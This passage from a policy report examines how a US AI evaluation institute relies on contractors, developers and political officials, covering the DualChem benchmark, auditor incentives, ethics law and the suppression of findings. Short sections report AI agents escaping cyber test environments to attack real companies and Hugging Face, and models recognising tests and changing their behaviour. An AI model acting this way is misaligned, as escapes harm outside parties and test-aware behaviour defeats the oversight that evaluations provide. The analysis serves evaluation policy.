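Other agencies help the institute when a test also serves their own work. Companies, nonprofits and universities help because the institute pays them, or because they expect some other benefit, such as government contacts, a better reputation or future sales.

The institute can't pay for much outside help. In its costing, IFP allots about $850,000 a year of a $10 million budget to contracts and grants for bringing in outside specialists "without building all capabilities in-house". If a specialist costs $500,000 a year with overhead, that is enough for fewer than two people. The institute therefore has good reason to use agreements under which it pays its partners nothing.

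### Four kinds of agreement

With a contract, the institute buys a specific product or service, such as 100 chemistry questions by a certain date. It can set terms on who owns the questions and whether the contractor may publish them. Contracts give the institute more control than any other arrangement, but federal purchasing is slow. The institute can buy faster through the General Services Administration's list of suppliers with prices negotiated in advance. Scale AI's benchmarking, red-teaming and safety evaluations became available through that list in May 2026 via a reseller, according to Scale AI and Carahsoft's *Scale AI GenAI Platform and Advanced Test & Evaluation Capabilities Now Available* (2026). The two companies claim that this cuts purchasing time from months to weeks.

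A grant pays for research with a public purpose rather than for a product the agency needs. The researchers choose most of their methods and normally publish what they find. Grants suit unsolved problems such as detecting backdoors, and IFP thinks people outside government can do much of that work. They are less useful when a developer offers a new model for 30 days, because the institute can't require the researchers to test it immediately.

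The institute does much of its work with outside partners under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which both sides contribute staff, equipment or intellectual property. The partner may also contribute funds, while the government may contribute resources "but not funds to non-Federal parties", according to the legal definition reproduced by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. Agencies must keep a partner's trade secrets confidential and can protect some information for up to five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*, a summary of the statute. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to take part, but it can also prevent the institute from publishing details that outsiders need to check a result.

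Members of the institute's consortium work with NIST on similar unpaid terms. They comment on draft guidance and share their methods, but membership does not give them access to unreleased models. Some members are AI developers, which have an interest in guidance that suits their products.

The table shows the usual terms, although a particular agreement can differ.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who sees an unreleased model | Who owns the test | Who may publish |
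|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The institute | The contractor, if the developer agrees | The government usually gets broad rights to new work, and the contractor keeps its existing tools | The institute, and the contractor if the contract allows it |
| Grant | The institute | Usually nobody, since the researchers work with released models | The researchers, with a licence for the government | The researchers |
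| CRADA | Each side covers its own costs | Whichever side the developer allows | The two sides agree on a division | Either side, within the confidentiality terms |
| Consortium | Members cover their own costs | Nobody, through membership alone | Members keep what they bring | NIST publishes the joint guidance |

Ownership of the test questions matters most when a partnership ends, because a partner that owns them can withdraw them or charge for them. The institute can then no longer compare new models with old ones. NIST avoids this problem in its AI Technology Evaluation, a program it unveiled in July 2026. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST will grade models in selected areas with its own exclusive data.

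The government can also negotiate testing rights when it buys AI products. GSA has drafted a contract clause that would let the government assess these products for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The clause would not help the government test models that are not yet for sale. The ideological criterion also shows how a buyer can write its political concerns into a test.

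### The 2023 dispute over grants

Within six weeks of the institute's founding, members of Congress raised concerns about how it would fund outside groups. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They were worried that the institute might fund these groups without enough transparency, and they asked how it would award and oversee the money, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) names all six.

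In the news story *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for congressional committee chairman Frank Lucas, described a NIST plan to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice. She said NIST officials told committee staff about the plan on 2 November, but failed to mention it at a public meeting on 17 November and at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The think tank in the headline is RAND, but Vaughan would not confirm or deny that it was one of the two groups.

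The six lawmakers also noted that research on testing AI was at an early stage and that experts had "significant disagreement" about how to measure or even define safety problems. This strengthened the case for open competition, because choosing a research group also meant choosing a method, and a competition would have forced NIST to publish its criteria. But competitions take months, the institute had almost no staff, and few groups had experience testing advanced models in 2023.

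NIST spokeswoman Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to AIPressRoom. No reply appears to be public. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluation and red-teaming, but it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

The lawmakers were not trying to deny the institute money. Two months later, three of them joined colleagues in asking for an extra $10 million to set it up (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024)). RAND is now one of the institute's research partners, but that alone does not mean the institute has paid it.

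### The Scale AI partnership

In February 2025 Scale AI became the first outside evaluator authorized to test models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale's research arm would design tests with the institute, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them for developers of any size. A developer could have its model tested once and choose to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad.

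Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing systems, which would be "costly and time-consuming" and unlikely to keep up with demand. The institute was too small to test every developer's models. But Scale sells testing, so it has an interest in persuading governments not to do their own. The institute also went on to complete dozens of evaluations.

The plan's main weakness was that developers could choose whether to share their results. If ten developers took a safeguards test, six passed, and only those six shared their results, the institute would see a pass rate of 100% instead of 60%. If developers had to register each test with the institute before taking it, the institute would at least know that four results were missing. Scale told FedScoop in October 2026 that it could not discuss its other work with the institute, so it is unclear how many developers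 have used the service.

### What DualChem measures

The partnership's first public product was DualChem, a benchmark that Scale published on 28 October 2026, about 20 months after announcing the agreement. It tests how models handle "dual-use" chemistry, which people can use for good or harm. According to Scale, earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem has realistic questions whose purpose is unclear. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesize a protein, since the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

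The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Experts assembled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale wanted questions that were new to every model, and it has withheld the data so that developers cannot train on it.

Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which generally answered about half of the questions correctly. The best models reached about 67%. The models' ratings of each question's danger differed significantly from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they recognized as potentially dual-use. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but her team found no such pattern.

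Developers could act on the finding about refusals by training models to weigh risks and benefits better. But a model that answers most dual-use questions isn't necessarily unsafe, since most people who ask them are probably students or working chemists. Someone has to judge how dangerous each question is before deciding which ones a model should have refused. The institute's own chemists could rate a sample of questions without seeing the ratings from Scale's experts, then compare the two sets of ratings.

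The accuracy scores are less informative about danger. Sehwag said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but a model's score alone cannot show this. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends measuring a model's effect on factors such as an attacker's speed, scale or need for expertise.

Errors also add up over a long procedure. If making a poison took five steps and the model had an independent 67% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only about 14% of the time (0.67⁵ ≈ 0.135). A trained chemist might notice and correct mistakes that a novice might miss.

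A study on Scale's research site, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), measured uplift more directly. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some with language models and some without, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with models were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a model's own score can overstate how much it would help a novice. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

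Human studies like this are slow and expensive. The institute could run the DualChem benchmark on each new model and save human studies for those that turn out to be unusually good at chemistry.

DualChem may not stay useful for long. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in similar biology tests no longer provide useful information, and that recent models' gains were concentrated in the hardest tasks. The best models still get about 200 of DualChem's 600 questions wrong, so the benchmark can still measure improvement, but the institute will eventually need harder questions. It could get them more easily if it had the right to adapt the test or hire another supplier to do so.

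### Scale's other customers

Scale AI's main business is supplying AI developers with training data. In describing its research arm, Scale mentions its "current partners in frontier model development" and offers its customers tailored evaluations. Meta, which is also an AI developer, took a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, according to a Reuters story listed in TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*. Scale therefore has a financial interest in some of the companies whose models it tests.

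This could lead Scale to go easy on an important customer or on Meta, or to be harder on Meta's competitors. Scale could also gain by making the risks look large, because that would increase demand for its tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the DualChem process "over and over again" in any field the government cares about.

The secret questions could also end up in training data. If the same chemists wrote questions for DualChem and examples for Scale's customers, they might accidentally reuse material. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Scale could reduce the risk by separating the two teams. The institute could also check for it by asking a university to write 100 new questions of the same kind. If most models did equally well on both sets but one customer's model fell from 67% to 50% on the new questions,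 the institute would have reason to suspect that the model had been trained on material close to DualChem.

An unpaid agreement does not remove these conflicts. The institute cannot pay Scale under a CRADA, so the company has to benefit in other ways, such as publicity, influence over the government's methods or later sales. An agency impressed by DualChem can already buy Scale's testing services from the GSA list.

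These commercial ties also have advantages. Scale works with many developers and has experience recruiting experts to write difficult questions, experience that a chemistry and biology team of about three people would find hard to build up. Scale also published DualChem when the institute was releasing little or no research of its own. A partner with the right to publish can therefore provide some protection against political control, if it isn't too worried about losing government business to use that right.

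Fenkell said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. For that, the institute needs the questions, the answer key, the experts' ratings and the models' full answers as well as the scores.

### Testing without sharing secrets

A developer does not want outsiders to copy an unreleased model, and an evaluator does not want the developer to see its test questions. In March 2026 the institute signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data that its owner will not share. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

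The work will use PySyft, OpenMined's free software. Typically, the data stays on its owner's computer, and a researcher sends a program to analyse it. The owner checks the program and releases only the result. For an AI evaluation, the institute might receive a model's score on a private chemistry test without getting a copy of the model or the questions.

This could let more outside experts take part in testing, but a score alone wouldn't be enough. The institute would still have to confirm that it had tested the right version of the model, and to read some of the answers, which the owner may want to keep private.

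### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

Good evidence on how payment affects an evaluator's findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the state regulator. The plants normally choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who reports too many violations may not be hired again.

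Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to remove this conflict of interest. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system. The other half kept the old one. The new system differed in how it assigned, paid and checked the auditors:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
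- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, about a fifth of them. In the second year, auditors who had reported accurately earned more.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, when about 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

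The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from recruiting more honest people.

### Applying the Gujarat results to AI

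Evaluators chosen and paid by the AI developer they evaluate have the same conflict of interest as auditors chosen and paid by a polluting plant in Gujarat. Even honest evaluators may give a good customer the benefit of the doubt when a result is unclear, as many AI results are.

The institute could copy parts of the new system by keeping a list of qualified contractors, assigning them to models at random, paying a fixed fee and repeating some of their work. Suppose a contractor falsifies the results of five out of 100 tasks. If the institute repeats 20 tasks chosen at random, it has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. The contractor would be taking a considerable risk, especially if one proven falsification meant losing future work.

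Checking a contractor's results need not cost much. If the institute spent $800,000 a year on outside tests, repeating a fifth of the tasks might cost about $160,000. But a repeated AI test can give a different result by chance, so a mismatch would not prove dishonesty. The institute would also have to read the contractor's transcripts.

Results for AI will probably be weaker than those Gujarat achieved for pollution. Engineers can measure dust in standard units and compare it with a legal limit, but evaluators have no agreed unit or limit for how much help a model gives a poisoner. An auditor could also honestly report the results of a badly designed chemistry test, and repeating that test more often would not reveal the flaw.

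The market for AI testing is also much smaller. If only three companies can run a demanding cyber test and two of them work for the developer, random assignment leaves the institute with one choice. Contractors such as Scale may also have other business with developers, and a fixed fee for one test would not change that.

In Gujarat, the regulator had legal power over the plants, which probably helps explain why the plants cut their pollution once the auditors reported it. The institute has no such power over developers and needs their permission to test an unreleased model. More honest reports would still be useful, but developers might not respond to them as the plants did.

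Duflo and colleagues also changed several things at once, so their experiment doesn't show how much each change would achieve alone. Central payment, for example, might do little without repeat measurements. An institute that could adopt only one of these reforms would have to guess which to choose.

Central payment also works best when whoever controls the money wants accurate findings, as the payer in Gujarat did. A contractor working for the institute has less reason to please developers, but it may worry about disappointing the administration. For example, if officials hoped for evidence that American models were ahead of Chinese ones, a contractor might choose tests on which American models do well. Random assignment and a fixed fee would also offer some protection against this, as long as officials could not remove a contractor from the list for results they disliked.

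### Keeping a contractor's test under control

A test can also cause harm while it is running. In 2026, some cyber tests that AI developers ran with Irregular, an AI security contractor, reached the systems of real companies. These were not government tests, but they show that an AI agent can get outside its test environment even when both a specialist and the developer, which knows the model best, are involved.

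A government client would have to supervise the testing as well as the final report. Before a test, the institute's security engineers should try to reach the internet from inside the test network. If they succeed, an agent probably can too. They should also check that every address and company name in the exercise belongs to the test, because an agent told to attack a fictional company could otherwise attack a real one with a similar name.

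During the test, someone other than the contractor should be able to see the network traffic and stop the run. Logs should go to a computer that neither the agent nor the contractor can alter. A long test needs people available overnight or an automatic shutdown if the agent contacts an unknown address. A team of three could not watch a week-long test around the clock without help.

The contract should also specify what happens if an agent escapes. It should set a deadline, perhaps one hour, for the contractor to tell the institute, and state who warns the affected company and who pays for the damage. It should also bar the contractor from restarting the test until the institute has confirmed the repair. The institute already advises developers to do this, and the contract would make it binding on the institute's own contractors.

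All this makes outside testing more expensive and requires skilled government staff. The institute has people who could do this work for cyber tests, which are also the tests most likely to lead to a break-in.

### More demand for auditors

The White House accord of September 2026 is likely to make outside evaluators harder to hire. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

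An external auditor might check only whether a company follows its own procedures, which requires different skills from testing a model for dangerous abilities. But auditors who want to know whether the procedures work will need some of the same engineers and security experts as the institute. If the auditor for each of the six companies employed ten such people, that would be 60 in total, almost three times the institute's estimated staff. In the short term, this demand could raise contractors' prices and draw away some of the institute's employees.

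Steady demand over several years could also increase the number of trained evaluators, giving the institute more contractors to choose from. Some proposals go further and would have the government license private auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors under the accord, though, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat. The institute should therefore ask a company whether it audits a developer, or hopes to, before hiring it to test that developer's model.

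## Dependence on the AI developers

Most advanced American models are closed, so anyone who wants to test one before its release needs the developer's permission. That includes the institute's own engineers, weapons scientists at Los Alamos and contractors such as Scale AI. Once a model is on sale, any of them can buy access, but the developer still sets the safeguards, may be able to read the testers' questions and can suspend their accounts.

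### The voluntary agreements

The institute signed its first access agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Secretary Lutnick's new mission and the AI Action Plan.

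Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer of frontier models was now taking part. That depends on whether Meta counts as major. Meta is not among the five developers taking part, although it was one of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

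NIST's announcement summarizes the agreements but does not include their text. The agreements let the institute test models before and after release, including in classified environments, and do joint research with the developers. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which implies that they sometimes don't. The announcement does not specify a minimum period of access, which models a developer has to offer, or whether the developer can review a report before the institute publishes it.

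The claim of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret for the same reason. It comes after a sentence about testing before release, testing after release and "other research", so the total may include all three. If the institute did all 40 after signing its first agreements, it completed about two a month. It had about 18 people to do the work, so many of these evaluations probably reused existing tests or covered only one or two subjects.

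The announcement soon disappeared. On 11 May the link led to an error page and later to the institute's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Staff were told to take the page down but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. On 24 November the institute's home page had a news item about GLM-5.2 but nothing about the agreements, though NIST may have restored the announcement elsewhere on its site.

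The agreements appear to be in force despite the web page's removal. The institute's careers page, which NIST updated on 30 September, still describes leading companies as voluntary partners in testing their most capable models before release.

### What a developer can decide

A developer chooses which version of a model to share with the institute. Companies often keep training a model until shortly before its release, and the released version may have tools that the test version lacked. For example, the test version might break into a simulated network in 20 of 100 attempts, and the released version in 35. If the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The institute can look for such gaps by repeating some of its tests after the release, but the public already has the stronger version by then.

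The developer also decides how long the test lasts and how many questions testers can send each hour. These limits matter most for attacks that a model completes only rarely. If a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, testers have a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A short test can therefore make a dangerous model look safe even when everyone is honest. The executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days, but a developer can offer less.

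Safeguards can greatly lower a model's test score. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the cyber tasks in a test and solves half of those it accepts. Its score is 10%. A version that never refuses might score 50%, which is a better measure of what an attacker could get from the model after finding a jailbreak. But testers who receive only that version can't find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The institute therefore needs both versions, and the developer has to specially prepare and secure the one that never refuses.

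A developer's internal information helps testers interpret a model's score. The model's written reasoning may show that it recognized the test and changed its behaviour. Details of the training data may show that the data included the answers. The institute can also use the developer's own test results to decide where to look first, and a description of the safeguards to decide which ones to attack. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the framework under the June order to face more probing questions about model design, training data and red-teaming. Participation is voluntary, so companies can still decline to answer.

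Developers have some good reasons to hold information back. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. According to Axios, the framework is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. Strict rules could persuade a company to share more with the institute.

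A government test just before a model's release comes too late to prevent accidents during development. In July 2026, for example, agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. To reduce this risk, the institute would need access to models that companies are still training or using internally. It is unclear from NIST's announcement whether the agreements require this.

### When access stops

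A developer can also end the cooperation or withhold a model from testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first, although it had let the institute test its earlier models before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to the model.

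Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute's larger budget and staff could not make up for the missing access.

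The American institute is less likely to lose access this way, because developers have reasons to stay on good terms with their own government. They also get free testing from people who may know about classified threats. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. This suggests that OpenAI does not find the tests a serious burden, though it might also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

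Developers can seek a favourable assessment from evaluators other than the institute. According to the Associated Press, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access and stop using them. If the public accepts a report from an evaluator that the developer hired, the developer needs the institute less. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing would then play.

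The risk of losing access could also affect what the institute publishes. If it harshly criticized an American model, the developer might give it a weaker version or later access next time. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this. But the institute has seldom taken this risk in its published work, because most of its detailed reports cover Chinese models that anyone can download.

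A legal duty to share models would make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill. The Next Web reports that an executive order President Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government. Trump cancelled the signing because he feared the order could weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web also reports that Commerce officials opposed moving evaluation to the intelligence agencies, partly because companies might stop cooperating. Because the government relies on voluntary access, developers have some influence over which part of it tests them.

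### A recruit with company shares

The institute also relies on developers for staff. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which set-up brings out its abilities and which faults its developer tends to overlook. Paul Christiano gained such experience at OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, Collin Burns came from Anthropic and gave up his shares in the company to become CAISI's director, but the White House removed him after four days.

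Federal law lets the institute hire such people but limits what they can work on. Suppose a researcher who owns $2 million of shares in a developer, Company A, leaves the company and joins the Frontier Assessment team.

The most important rule is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. It bars a federal employee from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" if the result would have a direct and predictable effect on her finances. Her husband's and young children's shares count as her own. If she owned shares in Company A, the law would almost certainly bar her from testing its new model, since a bad result could reduce their value.

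Testing the models of Company A's rivals could also be a problem, because customers might switch to Company A if she found a serious flaw in a competing model. An ethics official would have to decide how direct that effect was. Even a guideline for the whole industry might count as a particular matter if it focused on a small group of developers. If she kept her shares, she might be unable to do most of the job.

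She has several ways to resolve this:

- She can sell the shares. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that postpones the tax on her gain if she needs to sell because of a conflict and puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds. She has to get the certificate before the sale.
- She can keep a small holding. Regulations have long exempted publicly traded shares worth up to $15,000 when the matter involves specific companies. The exemption does not cover shares in a private company.
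- She can ask for a waiver. The official who appoints her can grant one if the interest is too small to affect the integrity of her work, which would be difficult to argue for $2 million.

Selling is harder if Company A is private, because the company may allow sales only at certain times or to buyers it approves. When she leaves, she will usually lose any shares she has not yet earned. She also gives up any later rise in the value of the shares. These losses add to the cut in salary, so the rule may deter the senior researchers the institute finds hardest to recruit.

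She still faces restrictions after selling. For a year after she leaves Company A, she should stay out of matters involving it if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless the agency decides that its need for her work outweighs that concern. The period is two years if Company A gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that she might join the government. The longer period discourages a company from using such payments to win the goodwill of someone who may later test its models.

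The same criminal law applies to a professor on loan from a university, and it treats her university's financial interests as her own. If a developer's research grant to the university depended on the result of a test, she would have to stay out of that test.

### Later employment

The researcher may want to return to industry after a few years. Once she starts discussing a job with a developer, she has to stop working on matters that affect its finances. After she leaves, she can never represent the company before the government on a specific matter she worked on personally, such as a dispute over a particular evaluation. For two years, the same limit applies to matters she was responsible for in her last year there. Senior officials also face a one-year limit on contacting their old agency on behalf of an employer that wants the agency to act.

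None of these rules bars her from taking the job. She could leave the institute on Friday and help Company B prepare for government tests on Monday, as long as other people dealt with the institute. Another criminal law forbids her to reveal companies' trade secrets that she learned as an official. But she would still know how the institute designs its tests, and Company B could benefit from that knowledge even if she never shared a test question.

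Conflict-of-interest rules deal with shareholdings much better than with the hope of a future job in industry. An official can check whether a tester has sold her shares, but not whether she softened a finding because she wanted a job in two years' time. The pay gap with industry could make the prospect of a job a strong incentive. It doesn't always favour leniency, though, because a tester who has found serious flaws in a rival's model would also be attractive to an employer.

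### Bias against lost knowledge

A ban on hiring from developers would avoid some of these conflicts, but the institute would lose a lot of knowledge. It loses less if researchers recuse themselves. Suppose a team of three divides its time equally among the five companies with agreements. If the new researcher sells her shares and avoids Company A for a year, she misses a fifth of the work, and her two colleagues can still test Company A's models. If the institute had not hired her, it would lose her work on all five companies.

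This works only if the team recruits from different companies. If all three had just left Company A, none of them could test its next model without special permission. The institute could avoid this by hiring from several developers and keeping at least one person on each team who has never worked for any of them.

Evaluators' knowledge can also bias their tests, even if they feel no loyalty to a former employer. A former Company A engineer knows how to get the best from its models but may set up a rival's model less well. After her year of recusal, her tests could make Company A look further ahead than it is. This would favor the company in a comparison of general ability, but would make its model look more dangerous in a test of weapons knowledge. Fixing the tasks and scoring in advance, as the staff did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, would not correct this error. A colleague who came from a different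 company would have to repeat the set-up.

Some of the institute's work does not require people who have worked at an AI developer. A conventional security expert can find many of the flaws in the software around a model, and a chemist can grade answers about poisons. Former employees of developers are most useful for working out whether a low score reflects the model's ability or a problem with the test. One or two of them on each relevant team would probably provide most of the benefit.

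### Exposure by source of expertise

The three sources of expertise face these pressures to different degrees.

| Pressure from developers | Institute staff | Laboratory scientists | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Need permission | Need permission, which the institute or their own department can obtain | Need permission, and a developer may also hire them directly |
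| Employees' shares in developers | Criminal law requires recusal | The law for federal employees generally doesn't apply, so the laboratory's contract has to | The same, so the institute's agreement has to set limits |
| Employer's income from developers | None | Some partnerships, but mostly federal money | Developers can be major customers |
| Hope of a job with a developer | Strong, with some legal limits afterwards | Strong for AI specialists, weaker for weapons scientists | Strong, with limits only in contracts |

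The institute's staff have the least financial exposure to AI developers, because their employer sells nothing to developers and conflict-of-interest law covers any shares they own. Weapons scientists at the national laboratories also have little to gain personally from pleasing an AI company, although their department wants its partnerships with AI companies to succeed. Outside evaluators are the most exposed, because a developer can influence both an evaluation company's sales and its employees' careers.

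The institute could reduce the difference by writing parts of the federal rules into its agreements. An evaluator might have to disclose which developers are its customers, keep employees who own shares in a developer away from that developer's models, and report any job talks its employees have with a developer during a test. A large company could probably absorb the cost of these rules, but a nonprofit with three qualified testers might have to turn down the work if one of them still owned shares from an old job.

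## Political control over staff and findings

Federal ethics law bars a tester from judging a company whose shares she owns, but it does little to stop officials above her from withholding her findings. Those officials can influence the institute's findings without changing any scores by choosing its director, deciding which reports to publish, raising or cutting its budget, and changing whom the staff answer to. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced one director within days, reportedly stopped the institute's public reports, and reportedly asked its staff to answer to the White House.

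### Four days in April

The director can decide which models the staff test first, who leads each team and when a draft is ready to publish. No statute creates the post or gives its holder a fixed term, so the Commerce Department can replace the director quickly.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term. The department publicly confirmed Fall's selection, but its explanation for replacing Burns came from an unnamed official in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

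The Washington Post gave a different account, summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. The dispute makes the Post's explanation plausible, but the department did not give it as the reason. If the account is right, the White House had initially overlooked Burns's most recent job.

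Burns had no time to approve or block a report, so his removal probably did not change any findings. It is more likely to have affected recruitment. A researcher who gives up company shares to join the institute now has to consider that she could lose the new job because of her old employer's quarrels.

### The June order on publication

Before an agency publishes a test report, colleagues usually check the methods, lawyers look for companies' secrets and senior officials approve publication. Those officials can suppress a finding by delaying approval. If a developer shares a model 30 days before its release and approval takes two months, the public will have been using the model for a month when the report appears.

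On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House rather than the Commerce Department, as one of these officials. In the only official response, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not address whether anyone had ordered the pause.

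In July, however, the institute published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, its findings on Kimi K3. The order may have allowed exceptions, officials may have relaxed it, or the Journal's sources may have overstated it. Both reports were about Chinese models, and this administration probably finds such reports easier to approve, although the GLM-5.2 report also included scores for American models.

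By 8 November the institute had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. Its Kimi K3 findings were then 15 weeks old. A gap of that length proves little by itself, because even more time passed between the institute's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evidence that officials imposed the halt still comes mainly from the Journal's unnamed sources.

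The reported reason for the pause has also weakened. The administration says it finished the order's framework for early access to models in August, though agencies may still be putting it into practice. The Journal linked the pause to concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern could justify delaying a warning about a flaw until the developer has fixed it, but it is a poor reason to withhold a summary of how a released model performed, since developers publish such summaries themselves.

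In a letter on 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He also noted that the June order lets the NSA director decide when to share the government's new classified assessments with developers and researchers. If the institute does not publish, the NSA will control much of what outsiders learn from government tests.

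### A second director leaves

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. It gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman took office only on 30 June, so he must have started looking almost immediately, which fits the official's account. But the department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, introduced Fall as "the next Director" and did not call the appointment temporary.

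The department expected to name a successor within weeks. Sixteen weeks later the institute still had no permanent director, and Raman was filling the post while running the rest of NIST. While Raman holds both jobs, the institute has one fewer senior person who could object if Raman wanted to change a report.

In a letter on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the deletion of the testing agreements from NIST's website and the block on publishing assessments. The letter set a deadline of 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna writes in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him. The Commerce Department has confirmed only the resignation.

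No reply to Khanna appears to be public. As the committee's senior Democrat, he could not compel answers, but a committee chair can usually issue subpoenas. The Democratic majorities elected in November are likely to investigate AI companies' conduct over the past two years, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Their committees could also demand the institute's unpublished reports and any written orders to withhold them.

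### Control through the budget

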